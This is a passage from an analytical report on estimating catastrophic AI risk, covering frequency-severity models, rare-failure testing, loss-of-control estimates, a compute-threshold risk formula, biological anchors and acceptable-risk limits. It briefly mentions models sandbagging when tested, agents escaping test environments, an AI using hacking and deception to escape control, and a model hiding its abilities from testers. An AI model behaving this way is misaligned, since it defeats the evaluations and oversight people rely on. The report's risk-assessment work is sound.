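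Trials that cover more of the process give unclear results. In Anthropic's trials, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory procedures as people without it, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Evaluators then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and the ratios were published without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. A model may also deliberately underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

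Anterola and colleagues would want a panel of specialists to estimate how much AI changes the chance of success at each stage, especially the physical ones. They caution that the obstacles at the physical stages may not last, because laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are already weakening them. A calculation based on one route also underestimates the chance of success for an attacker who has several ways past an obstacle. The lack of an estimate is therefore not evidence that the risk is low.

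### Frequency and severity

Insurers who cover disasters keep the frequency of an event separate from its severity. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply this to AI, starting from a standard insurance model:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

N is the number of harmful events in the period, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, events happen independently at a steady rate of λ a year. The probability that at least one event in t years causes a loss greater than z is then

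P = 1 − e^(−λ × t × q),

where q is the share of events whose loss exceeds z.

The assumption about how losses vary can change the cyber result a good deal, even when the number of attacks and their average cost stay the same. The model of Anterola and colleagues includes attacks on software suppliers, which reach many companies at once and cost $500 million on average. In the model, AI adds 0.35 successful attacks of this type a year. If every one cost exactly $500 million, none would reach California's threshold of $1 billion. If losses instead follow an exponential distribution, in which small losses are common and large ones become steadily rarer, about 13.5 percent of these attacks would cost more than $1 billion. Assuming exponential losses for every type of attack raises the added probability of a catastrophe from 0.26 percent to almost 5 percent a year.

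Carpenter and colleagues worry more about disasters that are missing from the model. They divide possible events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. To shrink the last group, they propose that a team write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters and pass them to experienced underwriters, who would estimate the probability and the loss. An agency would publish the results, commission a new scenario and repeat the process. The underwriters would work independently of the writers, which should make them less likely to be swayed by a good story.

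The United States already does something similar for terrorism. A government programme gave insurers a hypothetical scenario of a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind direction, and asked how much it would cost them. The insurers mainly had to estimate losses, which they could work out from the properties and workers they covered in the area. They did not have to estimate how likely the attack was, which is the harder part of estimating AI risk.

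A precise scenario is extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written. To estimate the risk of any radioactive bomb, an assessor has to add up many similar scenarios without counting any event twice. However many scenarios the assessor adds, nobody can tell how much of the risk comes from events that people haven't imagined. Writing scenarios is best for revealing gaps in an existing estimate, which is useful when a company claims to have covered everything.

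### Very rare failures of a finished model

A model could behave well in every safety test and still do something disastrous once in a billion requests. If it handled a billion requests a day, it would have a 63 percent chance of failing this way at least once on the first day. Random testing is a poor way to find such rare failures. After n tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, a million clean tests rule out rates above about three in a million, and ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion tests.

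The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has proposed other ways to estimate such probabilities. The tester first describes the inputs the model will receive and writes a program that recognises a catastrophic response. The tester can then estimate the probability using one of two main approaches.

Importance sampling means testing the model on suspicious inputs far more often than they would occur in practice, then correcting for this. If the tester makes one kind of input 1,000 times more common and it causes one failure per million tests, it causes one failure per billion inputs in normal use.

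The alternative is to extrapolate from the model's internal calculations. The tester records how certain numbers inside the model vary on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach a value that triggers the failure. The estimate is very sensitive to small errors. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, a value six standard deviations above the average occurs about once in a billion cases, while one five standard deviations above occurs about once in 3.5 million.

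In experiments the Center published in 2024, importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods. The models were tiny, and the "failure" was only the choice of a particular unlikely token. A real catastrophe may take thousands of steps and be hard for any program to recognise. The estimate also depends on how the tester describes the inputs, so a model that misbehaves only after a signal the tester never thought of would appear safe.

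### Loss of control

The chance that humans permanently lose control of AI is even harder to estimate. Anterola and colleagues did not try to model the harm from AI that automates AI research, because nothing like it has happened before. Instead, they proposed a warning level, which is reached when a company's models improve at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. By their calculation, Mythos Preview improved on Anthropic's earlier models at 2.7 times the earlier rate. A regulator can conclude from this that progress has sped up, but not how likely a disaster is.

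In what Gan describes as a worked example, the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues' research group, gives a 75 percent probability of losing control if AI development goes ahead at full speed. In this scenario, AI takes about 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, a rapid rise in capability that researchers often call a takeoff.

The 75 percent figure is a judgement. Gan uses it to set the level of danger in an economic model but says the model's numbers are the AI Futures Project's opinions, not parameters estimated from data. The group's reasons, given in *AI 2040*, concern the behaviour of companies as well as the technology. It thinks companies have no adequate plan for controlling superintelligent AI and expect to work out how as they go along. It also thinks the leading company will be only slightly ahead and will not slow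 down by itself. If the race continues, the group does not expect humans to stay in control.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's members, thinks researchers could probably make AI systems reliably follow human intentions if they had enough time, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. On this view, the danger comes largely from haste, so the 75 percent estimate would not apply to a slower takeoff.

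That makes the speed of the takeoff one of the main points of disagreement. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Such a person could accept the 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff and still give a much lower overall probability. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance of a full-speed takeoff, and put the risk in a slower one at 5 percent. Their overall estimate is

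0.20 × 75 percent + 0.80 × 5 percent = 19 percent.

Others reject the 75 percent estimate itself, perhaps because they think that AI systems are easier to control than the group believes, or that companies and governments would react to early accidents. The events of July 2026 offer some evidence for both sides, since OpenAI's agents escaped but the company then paused its training. The group's arguments are good reasons to take the danger seriously, but they don't justify an estimate of 75 percent rather than 30.

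Some decisions depend less than others on the exact probability. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and a 10 percent probability to 0.105, about 13 times less. Dividing the hazard in Gan's full-speed scenario by 13 would lower its final level from 1.20 to about 0.09 a month, still roughly nine times the monthly limit of 1 percent that Lifland and colleagues suggested. Someone who thinks the group exaggerates the danger several times over could therefore still conclude that the last months need a limit.

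The physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues want companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a very capable AI instead of relying on intuition. They call this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who considered the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Part of their proposal is to measure how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. In four simple games, they found that supervision worked less often as the gap in ability grew.

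One plan for controlling very capable AI is to have each model in a chain supervise a slightly stronger one. If the chain had five links and each had an independent 95 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would have a 0.95^5, or 77 percent, chance of holding, and the Compton constant would be 23 percent. But a failure rate measured in games between models is not the same as the probability of losing control of the world. People might notice a failed link and repair it, or the same flaw might break every link at once. Compton's colleagues could compare the heat that a nuclear reaction would produce with the heat that the air would lose. AI researchers have no equally well-tested theory for calculating their constant.

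### Which estimates depend on the size of a training run?

None of these methods takes the number of FLOP as an input. Their results depend on other things, some of which the size of a run affects:

| Estimate | What it depends on | How training size could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by Saeri and colleagues | The period, and whether people take precautions | It doesn't, because the experts considered AI in general |
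| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | The event and the period | It doesn't |
| Christiano's estimates | The period and, over three years, what companies do | It doesn't |
| Cyber model of Anterola and colleagues | A model's test results and who can use it | Through a forecast of the test results |
| Dark speculation | The details of each scenario | Through the scenario, if it names a type of model |
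| Rare-failure estimation | A finished model and its inputs | Through a comparison of models of different sizes |
| AI Futures Project's 75 percent | A full-speed takeoff | Through the effect of compute on its speed |
| Compton constant | The gap between an AI and its supervisor | Through a forecast of that gap |

The cyber model comes closest to what company A needs before its run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the company's current AI model completes the simulated attack 60 percent of the time, and the safety team predicts 80 percent for the new one. If nothing else changed, the extra harm from attacks on large companies would rise from $12 billion to $16 billion a year. The team could repeat the calculation for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the difference between the two runs would estimate how much the additional training adds to this risk. That estimate would be subject to any error in the capability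 forecast, as well as the sevenfold disagreement about the chance of success.

For loss of control, the team has no such link. It cannot tell from the expert figures whether a run a third of the size would carry a third of the risk, almost the same risk or almost none.

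## Calculating risk as a function of training size

The team could answer that question with a curve showing the risk of a run at every size. It can build one from the danger threshold, the level of effective compute at which a model could first cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where this threshold lies, but the team can express its uncertainty as a probability distribution and calculate how likely a given run is to cross the threshold.

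### The formula

Training runs differ so much in size that powers of ten are easier to work with. Let c be the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, so that a run of 10^26 FLOP has a c of 26. The team needs two inputs:

- F(c), the probability that the danger threshold lies below c
- p, the probability that crossing the threshold ends in catastrophe.

The second input is less than 1 because a model that could cause a catastrophe won't necessarily do so. It may behave well, or its developer's safeguards may hold.

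If the most capable existing model is at a and the new run would reach b, then

risk = p × [F(b) − F(a)] / [1 − F(a)].

F(b) − F(a) is the probability that the threshold lies between the old model and the new one. The formula assumes that the old model has not crossed the threshold, so the threshold must lie above a. Dividing by 1 − F(a), the probability that the threshold lies above a, gives the probability that the new model crosses it given that the old one did not. Multiplying by p, the probability that a crossing leads to catastrophe, gives the probability of a catastrophe.

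Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold follows a normal distribution with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2, so it has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. The frontier is at 26, and p is 10 percent. Of 1,000 equally likely positions for the threshold, about 159 are below 26, so the team discards them. Of the other 841, 150 are between 26 and 27. A run ten times larger than the frontier therefore has a 17.8 percent chance of crossing the threshold and a 1.8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

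The team can also start from a risk tolerance and work backwards to the largest run it can permit. If it accepts a risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of a crossing can be no more than 1 percent, and the run can be only 1.17 times the size of the frontier run. The table compares these results with those for a distribution centred on 10^31 FLOP. It includes company A's planned run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming the company uses the same methods as for its last model, which took 10^26 FLOP.

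| | Threshold centred on 10^28 | Threshold centred on 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of company A's run | 0.77 percent | 0.057 percent |
| Risk of a run 10 times the frontier | 1.8 percent | 0.17 percent |
| Largest run with a risk of 0.1 percent | 1.17 times the frontier | 5.2 times the frontier |

Company A could go ahead in one case but not in the other.

The width of the distribution also affects the risk, especially if the threshold seems far away. With a mean of 31, a standard deviation of 1 gives the tenfold run a risk of about 0.0003 percent, while a standard deviation of 3 gives 0.46 percent, more than a thousand times as much. An analyst who reports a tiny risk may simply be very confident that the danger is distant.

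Because the formula uses effective compute, better training methods use up the permitted increase even if runs stay the same size. If training became six times more efficient each year, efficiency gains alone would use up the factor of 1.17 in about a month and the factor of 5.2 in about 11 months.

Dividing a large advance into small ones doesn't reduce the risk by itself. With the threshold centred on 10^28, about 20 successive runs, each with a 0.1 percent risk, would take the frontier from 10^26 to 10^27. Their combined risk would be about 1.8 percent, the same as for a single tenfold run. Small steps help if the developer tests each model and stops when it finds something alarming. Otherwise, a limit on the risk of each run has to come with a limit on the number of runs.

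### The effect of p

The risk of a run is proportional to p, but the size of the largest permitted run is not:

| p | Centred on 10^28: risk of a tenfold run | Centred on 10^28: largest run at 0.1 percent | Centred on 10^31: risk of a tenfold run | Centred on 10^31: largest run at 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.18 percent | 4.0 times | 0.017 percent | 316 times |
| 10 percent | 1.8 percent | 1.17 times | 0.17 percent | 5.2 times |
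| 50 percent | 8.9 percent | 1.03 times | 0.83 percent | 1.6 times |

If p is no higher than the tolerance, the formula permits a run of any size, because the risk would be acceptable even if the model were certain to cross the threshold. If the tolerance is 0.1 percent, someone who trusts a company's safeguards to keep p below that level therefore has no reason to limit training. Two people who agree on how capable a model will be can still disagree about whether to limit its size, because they estimate p differently.

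### Has someone already crossed the threshold?

A lack of catastrophes so far is only weak evidence that nobody has crossed the threshold. If p is 10 percent, nine in ten crossings don't end in catastrophe. In the example centred on 10^28, the chance that the frontier is already past the threshold is 15.9 percent before taking the lack of catastrophes into account. Taking it into account lowers the chance only to 14.5 percent, even assuming that any catastrophe would have happened by now. The formula treats this chance as zero. If the frontier is in fact past the threshold, existing models are already dangerous, and cancelling the next run won't remove the danger.

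Tests of existing models can provide better evidence, but the conclusion depends on the event. Anterola and colleagues' cyber model suggests that public access to the leading models of April 2026 already raised the chance of a cyberattack large enough to meet California's definition of catastrophe. For that event, somebody has probably already crossed the threshold, so the team should estimate the harm directly instead of using the formula. For a permanent loss of human control, the assumption that nobody has crossed the threshold is more reasonable.

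### Where the curve came from

The best-known attempts to draw a curve like F were forecasts of when AI would transform the world, not of when it would become dangerous. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take, with the methods of the time, to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

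Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made several guesses about how much computation it took to produce one. These guesses became known as biological anchors. Epoch AI's summary gives the median and weight for each:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5 percent |
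| Short horizon | A neural network as powerful as the brain that can learn from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^32 | 15 percent |
| Genome | A network as powerful as the brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10 percent |
| Medium horizon | Like the short horizon, but with minutes to days of experience at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30 percent |
| Long horizon | Like the short horizon, but with days to decades of experience at a time | 10^37 | 20 percent |
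| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10 percent |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that all the anchors were much too low. Some inputs were extremely rough. For the evolution anchor, for example, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. Combining the anchors with forecasts of how much compute developers could afford gave a probability of about 8 percent for transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100.

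*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) added the effect of AI on AI research itself. In its best-guess scenario, AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, would take 10^32 FLOP with 2020 methods. AI that could do all of them would take 10^36 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much, although Davidson considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. In the simulations, progress sped up as AI took over more of the research, and the median time between the two levels was about three years. With Cotra's compute requirements, the median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks moved from 2053 to 2043.

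Both forecasts now look too slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but efficiency tripled annually. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Cotra had based the estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition and had acknowledged that it was the least researched part of the model. With corrected growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

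In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) had already raised the probability of transformative AI to 15 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050, partly because progress had been surprisingly fast. Another reason was a lower bar for what counts as transformative, which moves the whole probability curve towards smaller training runs.

Faster algorithmic progress moves the frontier further along the curve without changing the curve itself. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Six years of growth at the expected rate would have brought the frontier to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, measured with 2020 methods, while the higher rate would have brought it to about 1.5 × 10^29. A normal distribution with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 3, on a log10 FLOP scale, roughly fits the anchors. If p is 10 percent, a run ten times larger than the frontier then has a risk of 0.03 percent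 at the expected rate and 0.29 percent at the higher one. Assuming the expected rate when the higher one is correct would make the estimated risk more than eight times too low, even if the curve is right.

An analyst can make the same mistake by mixing reference years. If methods improve threefold a year, one FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 3^6, or 729, FLOP in 2020. A threshold of 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods is therefore about 10^28 FLOP with 2026 methods. Someone who compared the old threshold directly with the number of FLOP in a new run would report the 0.17 percent in the first table instead of the correct figure of about 1.8 percent.

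Even a perfect forecast of transformative AI would not give the danger threshold. Davidson says the model can predict milestones such as AI adding $10 trillion a year to the economy, but not "AI kills us all if it's not aligned". But Davidson thinks AI that can replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to. On that view, the requirement for full automation is an upper limit on the threshold for losing control. The threshold could be much lower, because an AI might need only a few skills, such as hacking and deception, to escape human control.

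### Using the curve without a record of disasters

The team can't check its curve against past AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) accepts that nobody can quantify AI risk as precisely as the risk of flying, but still favours a compute limit, which a panel of experts would revise whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. These revisions would correct for better methods, but the panel wouldn't learn from them how close the original limit was to the danger threshold.

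*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed judgements, and doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

Rough numbers can be useful before better ones are available, but they settle a decision only if the answer is the same across the plausible range. Under the two distributions, the risk of company A's run is 0.77 percent and 0.057 percent. A tolerance of 1 percent would allow the run under both, and a tolerance of 0.01 percent would forbid it. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, the decision depends on where the threshold lies, which nobody can measure.

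### Safety research and use after training

The formula treats p as fixed, although much safety research aims to reduce it. In Gan's scenario, a company that put all its compute into safety research could halve the hazard in 2.9 months. Company A would need about three halvings, or nine months, to cut its run's risk from 0.77 to 0.1 percent, if better methods didn't make the planned run more powerful in the meantime. If this research were half as productive, it would take about a year and a half. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, and Gan fitted the figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements.

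The value of p may also depend on how much training size increases. A small step past the threshold would produce a barely dangerous model, which researchers might be able to study and contain. A run 100 times larger might go far past the threshold before anyone had seen a mildly dangerous model. Using the same p for both probably understates the risk of very large runs.

The team also has to decide which part of a model's life p covers. If it covers only training and testing, the formula gives the step risk, and the team must add the state hazard from using the model:

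total risk = 1 − (1 − step risk) × e^(−h × m).

Here h is the state hazard per month and m is the number of months in use. Suppose company A's model has a state hazard of 0.05 percent a month (an invented figure) and stays in use for two years. With the threshold centred on 10^28, the total risk is 1.95 percent, compared with 0.77 percent for the step risk alone. Most of the risk would come from using the model, and shorter or more restricted use might reduce it more than a smaller training run would.

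### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers shouldn't accept this number as it stands, because it is only the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, A a sound argument and ¬A a flawed one. Then

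P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A).

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a one-in-a-million risk. The overall probability of disaster is then about a thousand times the reported one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic, since one estimate suggests that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in top journals.

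Ord and colleagues separate three kinds of error. The underlying theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactive heat. The model may leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected reactions involving lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Finally, someone may make an arithmetic mistake.

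One of their examples is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator. Some people feared it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the risk it estimated.

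The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth's long survival, and people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however dangerous the universe was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected risk estimate was even lower than the original, but nobody could have known when the collider started that the flaw was harmless. The same reasoning weakens any claim that AI must be safe because it hasn't killed everyone yet.

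A training-risk curve rests on much weaker theory than particle physics, and one badly estimated growth rate was enough to spoil the biological anchors forecast. Suppose, then, that company A's calculation has a 20 percent chance of being seriously wrong, and that the run has a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if it is. With the threshold centred on 10^31, the estimate becomes

0.8 × 0.057 percent + 0.2 × 1 percent ≈ 0.25 percent.

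The corrected risk is more than four times the original estimate and well above the tolerance of 0.1 percent. With the threshold centred on 10^28, the same correction raises the risk only from 0.77 to 0.81 percent. Ord and colleagues explain that the correction matters most when the calculated risk is very low. For a high estimate such as 75 percent, doubts about the argument would normally lower the figure.

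The second term also sets a minimum estimate of 0.2 percent, even if the curve gives the run a risk of zero. Shrinking the run lowers that minimum only if the team has a separate reason to think a smaller run is safer, such as the new model being more similar to ones people have already tested.

Ord and colleagues argue that this way of thinking does not forbid everything, even though no argument is certain, because some actions have no plausible way of destroying the world. Dropping a pencil is no more likely to do it than not dropping one, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the problem of acting on tiny probabilities hardly arises for AI, because the probabilities people have proposed are far from tiny.

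The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The safety case for a later particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, had three layers. Any tiny black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged ones in nature would already have proved harmless. If that was wrong too, the survival of dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

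Company A could combine its curve with tests during training for the skills that a model would need to escape control. If the argument from these tests had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the curve, there would be only a 2 percent chance that both were wrong. If either argument alone were enough to support the figure of 0.057 percent, the estimate would fall from 0.25 to about 0.08 percent, back under the tolerance. However, the two arguments might not be independent, because a model that was much more capable than the curve predicted might also be better at hiding its abilities from the testers.

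Ord and colleagues also recommend splitting the assessors into two teams, one trying to estimate the risk objectively and the other trying to show that the danger is real. If a model of the risk also predicts smaller, more frequent accidents, assessors can compare those predictions with what happens. For AI, they could predict how often agents will escape from test environments or break into other companies' systems, then count the incidents.

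## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The 0.1 percent tolerance in company A's calculations was only an illustration. A real decision-maker would have to defend the figure they chose. They could copy the limits that governments set for deadly accidents in other industries, or work out how much risk the benefits of AI are worth.

### Limits in other industries

Government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicine, according to *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report from the Brussels think tank CFG. The agencies weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers, and companies then have to show that their products are safe enough.

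Agencies often set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once than for isolated deaths, because a disaster usually points to a serious safety failure. In a 2016 survey of these limits by Flamberg and colleagues, cited by IAPS, the maximum allowed frequency of accidents with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from 10^-4 a year (one accident in 10,000 years) to 10^-10 (one in 10 billion years). Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the loosest limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The strictest limit covers hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic, many of which may be unable to meet it. Agencies often add a "broadly acceptable" level, generally a hundred times lower than the maximum.

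Regulators can express such limits as a frequency-fatality curve, or F-N curve:

F(N) = k / N^a

F(N) is the highest acceptable yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths. The constant k sets the overall strictness, and a sets how quickly the limit tightens as accidents get deadlier. If a is 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, so a limit of 10^-4 per year for 1,000 deaths becomes 10^-7 for a million. If a is 2, as in a Dutch rule, the limit for a million deaths is 10^-10.

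Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to each of two existing risks its neighbours face, accidental death and death from cancer. The commission also uses a supporting goal of at most one case of severe core damage per reactor in 10,000 years. A country with 100 reactors that only just met this goal would expect one such accident a century. Severe core damage does not always kill people, however. About half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, with no known deaths.

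### Why the proposed AI ceiling is so much higher

Lifland and colleagues suggested a ceiling of 1 percent a month for each AI company, which comes to about 11 percent a year. The table compares this ceiling with the limits above.

| Limit | Event | Highest yearly probability | How many times higher the AI ceiling is |
|---|---|---|---|
| British limit of 1991 | 1,000 or more deaths | 10^-4 | 1,100 |
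| Later British limit | 1,000 or more deaths | 10^-5 | 11,000 |
| Czech limit | 1,000 or more deaths | 10^-10 | 1.1 billion |
| British limit of 1991, extended with a = 1 | 8 billion deaths | 1.25 × 10^-11 | 9 billion |

The last row stretches the curve far beyond the accidents that regulators had in mind, but an AI takeover could be that deadly.

Lifland and colleagues call their own risk ceiling "enormously high". They compare it with American aviation rules, which allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If the risk is spread evenly over a month, their ceiling allows about 14,000 times as much per hour.

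They chose it because they think the United States could not do much better alone. In their example, the monthly figure comes from a total risk of 40 percent, which is about as low as regulation could bring it while keeping American companies ahead of Chinese ones. They expect even this to be hard to achieve, since each new model could be more capable than its developer planned for. They would tighten the limit if China regulated too, and might relax it if China sped up.

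The 1 percent is therefore an estimate of what is achievable during a race, and is weak evidence of how much risk people would accept. An aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft without another country flying it instead. If China would not press ahead while American companies waited, most of the case for such a loose limit disappears.

Adopting the strictest industrial limits would amount to a ban, because no existing method could show that an AI model's risk is below one in 10 billion. IAPS acknowledges that very low probabilities are hard to measure. It proposes using the industrial limits to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, based on its risk before those safeguards are added. Anthropic's early policy was probably much looser. One tentative threshold applied only once AI had become the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Researchers have put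 the risk of a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths above 1 percent a year without any help from AI, so AI could have added about that much risk, 100 times the loosest industrial limit, before crossing the threshold.

If company A made one such run a year, the risk would exceed the 1991 British limit under both of the earlier risk curves, which gave 0.77 and 0.057 percent. But that limit was written for ordinary industrial sites, and an AI that cured diseases and multiplied incomes might justify more risk than a chemical plant.

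### Trading growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year but has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. The society should continue as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g.

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of c. For the average American, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. The left side is the expected loss from another year of use, and the right side is the gain. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, the average American should accept a risk of up to 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Consumption would have to grow by about 72 percent a year to justify the 1 percent monthly ceiling in this model, even for a single company.

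As people get richer, they value their lives more compared with extra income, so the society eventually stops. How soon depends on γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a maximum that even infinite wealth can't exceed. With 10 percent growth and a risk of 1 percent a year, the results are:

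| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent |

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead, the society should stop immediately in all three cases, because g/δ is then 5, which is below 6. Jones made up both risk figures, and they differ by less than the expert estimates do.

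In a second version, the society takes the whole risk at once. It should go ahead if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI),

where U is the total well-being of everyone over time, with later years counting for less. Jones calculates this cutoff for an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and for one that makes everybody infinitely rich at once. In some cases AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

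| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent | 27 percent |

Longer lives matter so much because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Lifland and colleagues' ceiling is based on a total risk of 40 percent, which is acceptable in only three of the twelve cases, all with γ close to 1. However, Jones compares using AI with never using it, while Lifland and colleagues compare a regulated race with an unregulated one.

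Giving more weight to future years can raise or lower the cutoff. With γ at 3, infinite consumption and no change in lifespan, it lowers the cutoff from 2.6 to 0.9 percent. The cutoff falls to zero if future years count fully, because society would then be risking an endless future. If AI halves the death rate, the same increase in weight raises the cutoff from 27 to 91 percent, because many future generations would also live longer.

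The 91 percent partly reflects population growth, because Jones keeps the birth rate constant while fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

Company A would also have to convert the total acceptable risk into a limit for one run. Suppose society accepts a 1.9 percent risk for the whole transition, and the industry completes it in 20 equally risky runs. Each run may then carry a risk of about 0.1 percent, so company A's run is acceptable only if the danger threshold is centred on 10^31 FLOP. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable total rises to 26.5 percent and the limit per run to about 1.5 percent, which would allow the run under both curves.

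*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later study of the same trade-off, does not settle on one number either, but it concludes that society is spending far too little on AI safety even under cautious assumptions.

### Trading early death against longer life

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. It compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

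In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 97 percent. If AI would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

These are break-even points for a choice between launching now and never launching. The acceptable risk is much lower if safety research can reduce the danger first. Suppose it cuts the risk at a continuous rate r a year, while m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date shows that waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to

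p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400, and risk falls by 10 percent a year, then r is about 0.105 and p is about 19 percent. Faster safety research lowers p because each month of waiting then reduces risk by more.

The answer changes again if the aim is for humanity to survive, whoever its members are. Ordinary deaths then no longer count against waiting, since new people are born. The danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses this kind of trade-off and finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble. If other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year (an invented figure) and a successful AI would remove them, the acceptable risk is 0.001 / (0.001 + r).

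| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Acceptable risk, counting only people alive today | Acceptable risk, counting only humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 0.14 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 0.04 percent |

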